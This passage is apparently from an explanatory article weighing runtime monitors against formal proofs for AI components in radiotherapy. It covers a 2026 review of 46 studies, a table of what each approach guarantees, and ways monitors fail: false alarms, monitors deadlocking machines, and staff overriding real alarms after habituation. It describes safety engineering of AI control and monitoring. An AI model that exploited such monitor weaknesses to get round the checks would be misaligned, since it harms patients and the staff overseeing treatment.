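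### What 46 studies covered

For the 2026 review, Newcomb searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed studies, published from 2020 to June 2025, that applied formal methods to machine learning for safety-critical uses. Of the 916 papers found, 46 were relevant. Researchers analysed the learned component with bounds, solvers or optimisation in 27 of them, and used model checking in nine. Only nine others concerned runtime monitors, related devices that correct unsafe actions, or barrier functions. The remaining study estimated risks from simulated runs.

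The gaps Newcomb identifies apply to both approaches. The studies dealt with small or medium-sized networks, and many tested their methods only on small, specialised problems and never in real use. Nearly all applied formal methods after training, with little effort to use the results to improve the network. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discussed their limitations.

Newcomb's list of application areas includes no medical devices, so the review supports conclusions about radiotherapy only by analogy. Its search also excluded papers that were not peer-reviewed or did not mention testing or traditional verification. Kushner and colleagues' 2020 work on glucose networks is not among the 46 papers reviewed. The review is therefore good evidence of what researchers commonly do, but the absence of an approach from it is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

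### What each approach guarantees, and what it costs in treatments

| | Monitor with a dose cap | Proof about the network |
|---|---|---|
| The AI asks for ten times the dose | The beam stops at or before 2.20 Gy | This cannot happen if a tool has proved an output limit for every input |
| The AI aims at the wrong tissue | Treatment goes ahead | Treatment goes ahead, even if the outline is provably stable |
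| The AI becomes much larger | The proof is unaffected | The tools may no longer finish |
| Developers retrain the AI | The proof still holds | Somebody has to repeat the proof |
| A fault occurs between the AI and the beam | The cap still holds if the monitor, sensor and relay work | The proof does not cover it |

The monitor is the better choice for limiting the dose. A proof about the planner can still be useful because it can prevent a bad plan instead of interrupting it, but it would not protect the patient if another program altered the plan afterwards.

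A monitor that enforces a simple dose cap rarely blocks a legitimate treatment, because the cap is set above any reading in a normal session. It does so only if the sensor is faulty or somebody has set the wrong cap.

Monitors that try to catch subtler errors are more likely to interrupt treatment needlessly. Cheng developed one that warns when the activity inside a network resembles nothing seen in its training data. Such a warning might mean that a patient's anatomy is unusual and the AI's outline needs checking. However, Newcomb notes that these monitors can give many false alarms in real use, which led Cheng to propose a more robust version. If a monitor wrongly interrupted 1% of sessions, a clinic that gives 10,000 sessions a year would have 100 needless interruptions. A patient with 30 sessions would have a 26% chance of at least one, assuming the alarms are independent.

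Using several monitors can also keep machines from moving. If one AI moved the couch and another the gantry, each with its own collision monitor, both machines might stand still because neither monitor could rule out that the other machine would cause a collision. Xiao and colleagues addressed this for groups of learning programs by merging their monitors when the programs block one another and separating them afterwards.

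A proof about the network adds no work during treatment unless the clinic requires a new proof for every answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to be provably stable. One design, trained to be stable under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, classified 84% of test images correctly, and 66% of all images were both correctly classified and provably stable. Training the same design for changes of up to 8/255 reduced these figures to 57% and 35%. If an outlining program performed like the first classifier, staff might have to review up to a third of its outlines because the tool could not prove them stable. They would also have to review the rest, because a stable outline can be wrong.

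If staff can override a monitor, frequent false alarms can lead them to override real ones too, as happened with the Therac-25, whose operators had become used to harmless faults. If staff can't override it, every false alarm delays a treatment that the patient needs.
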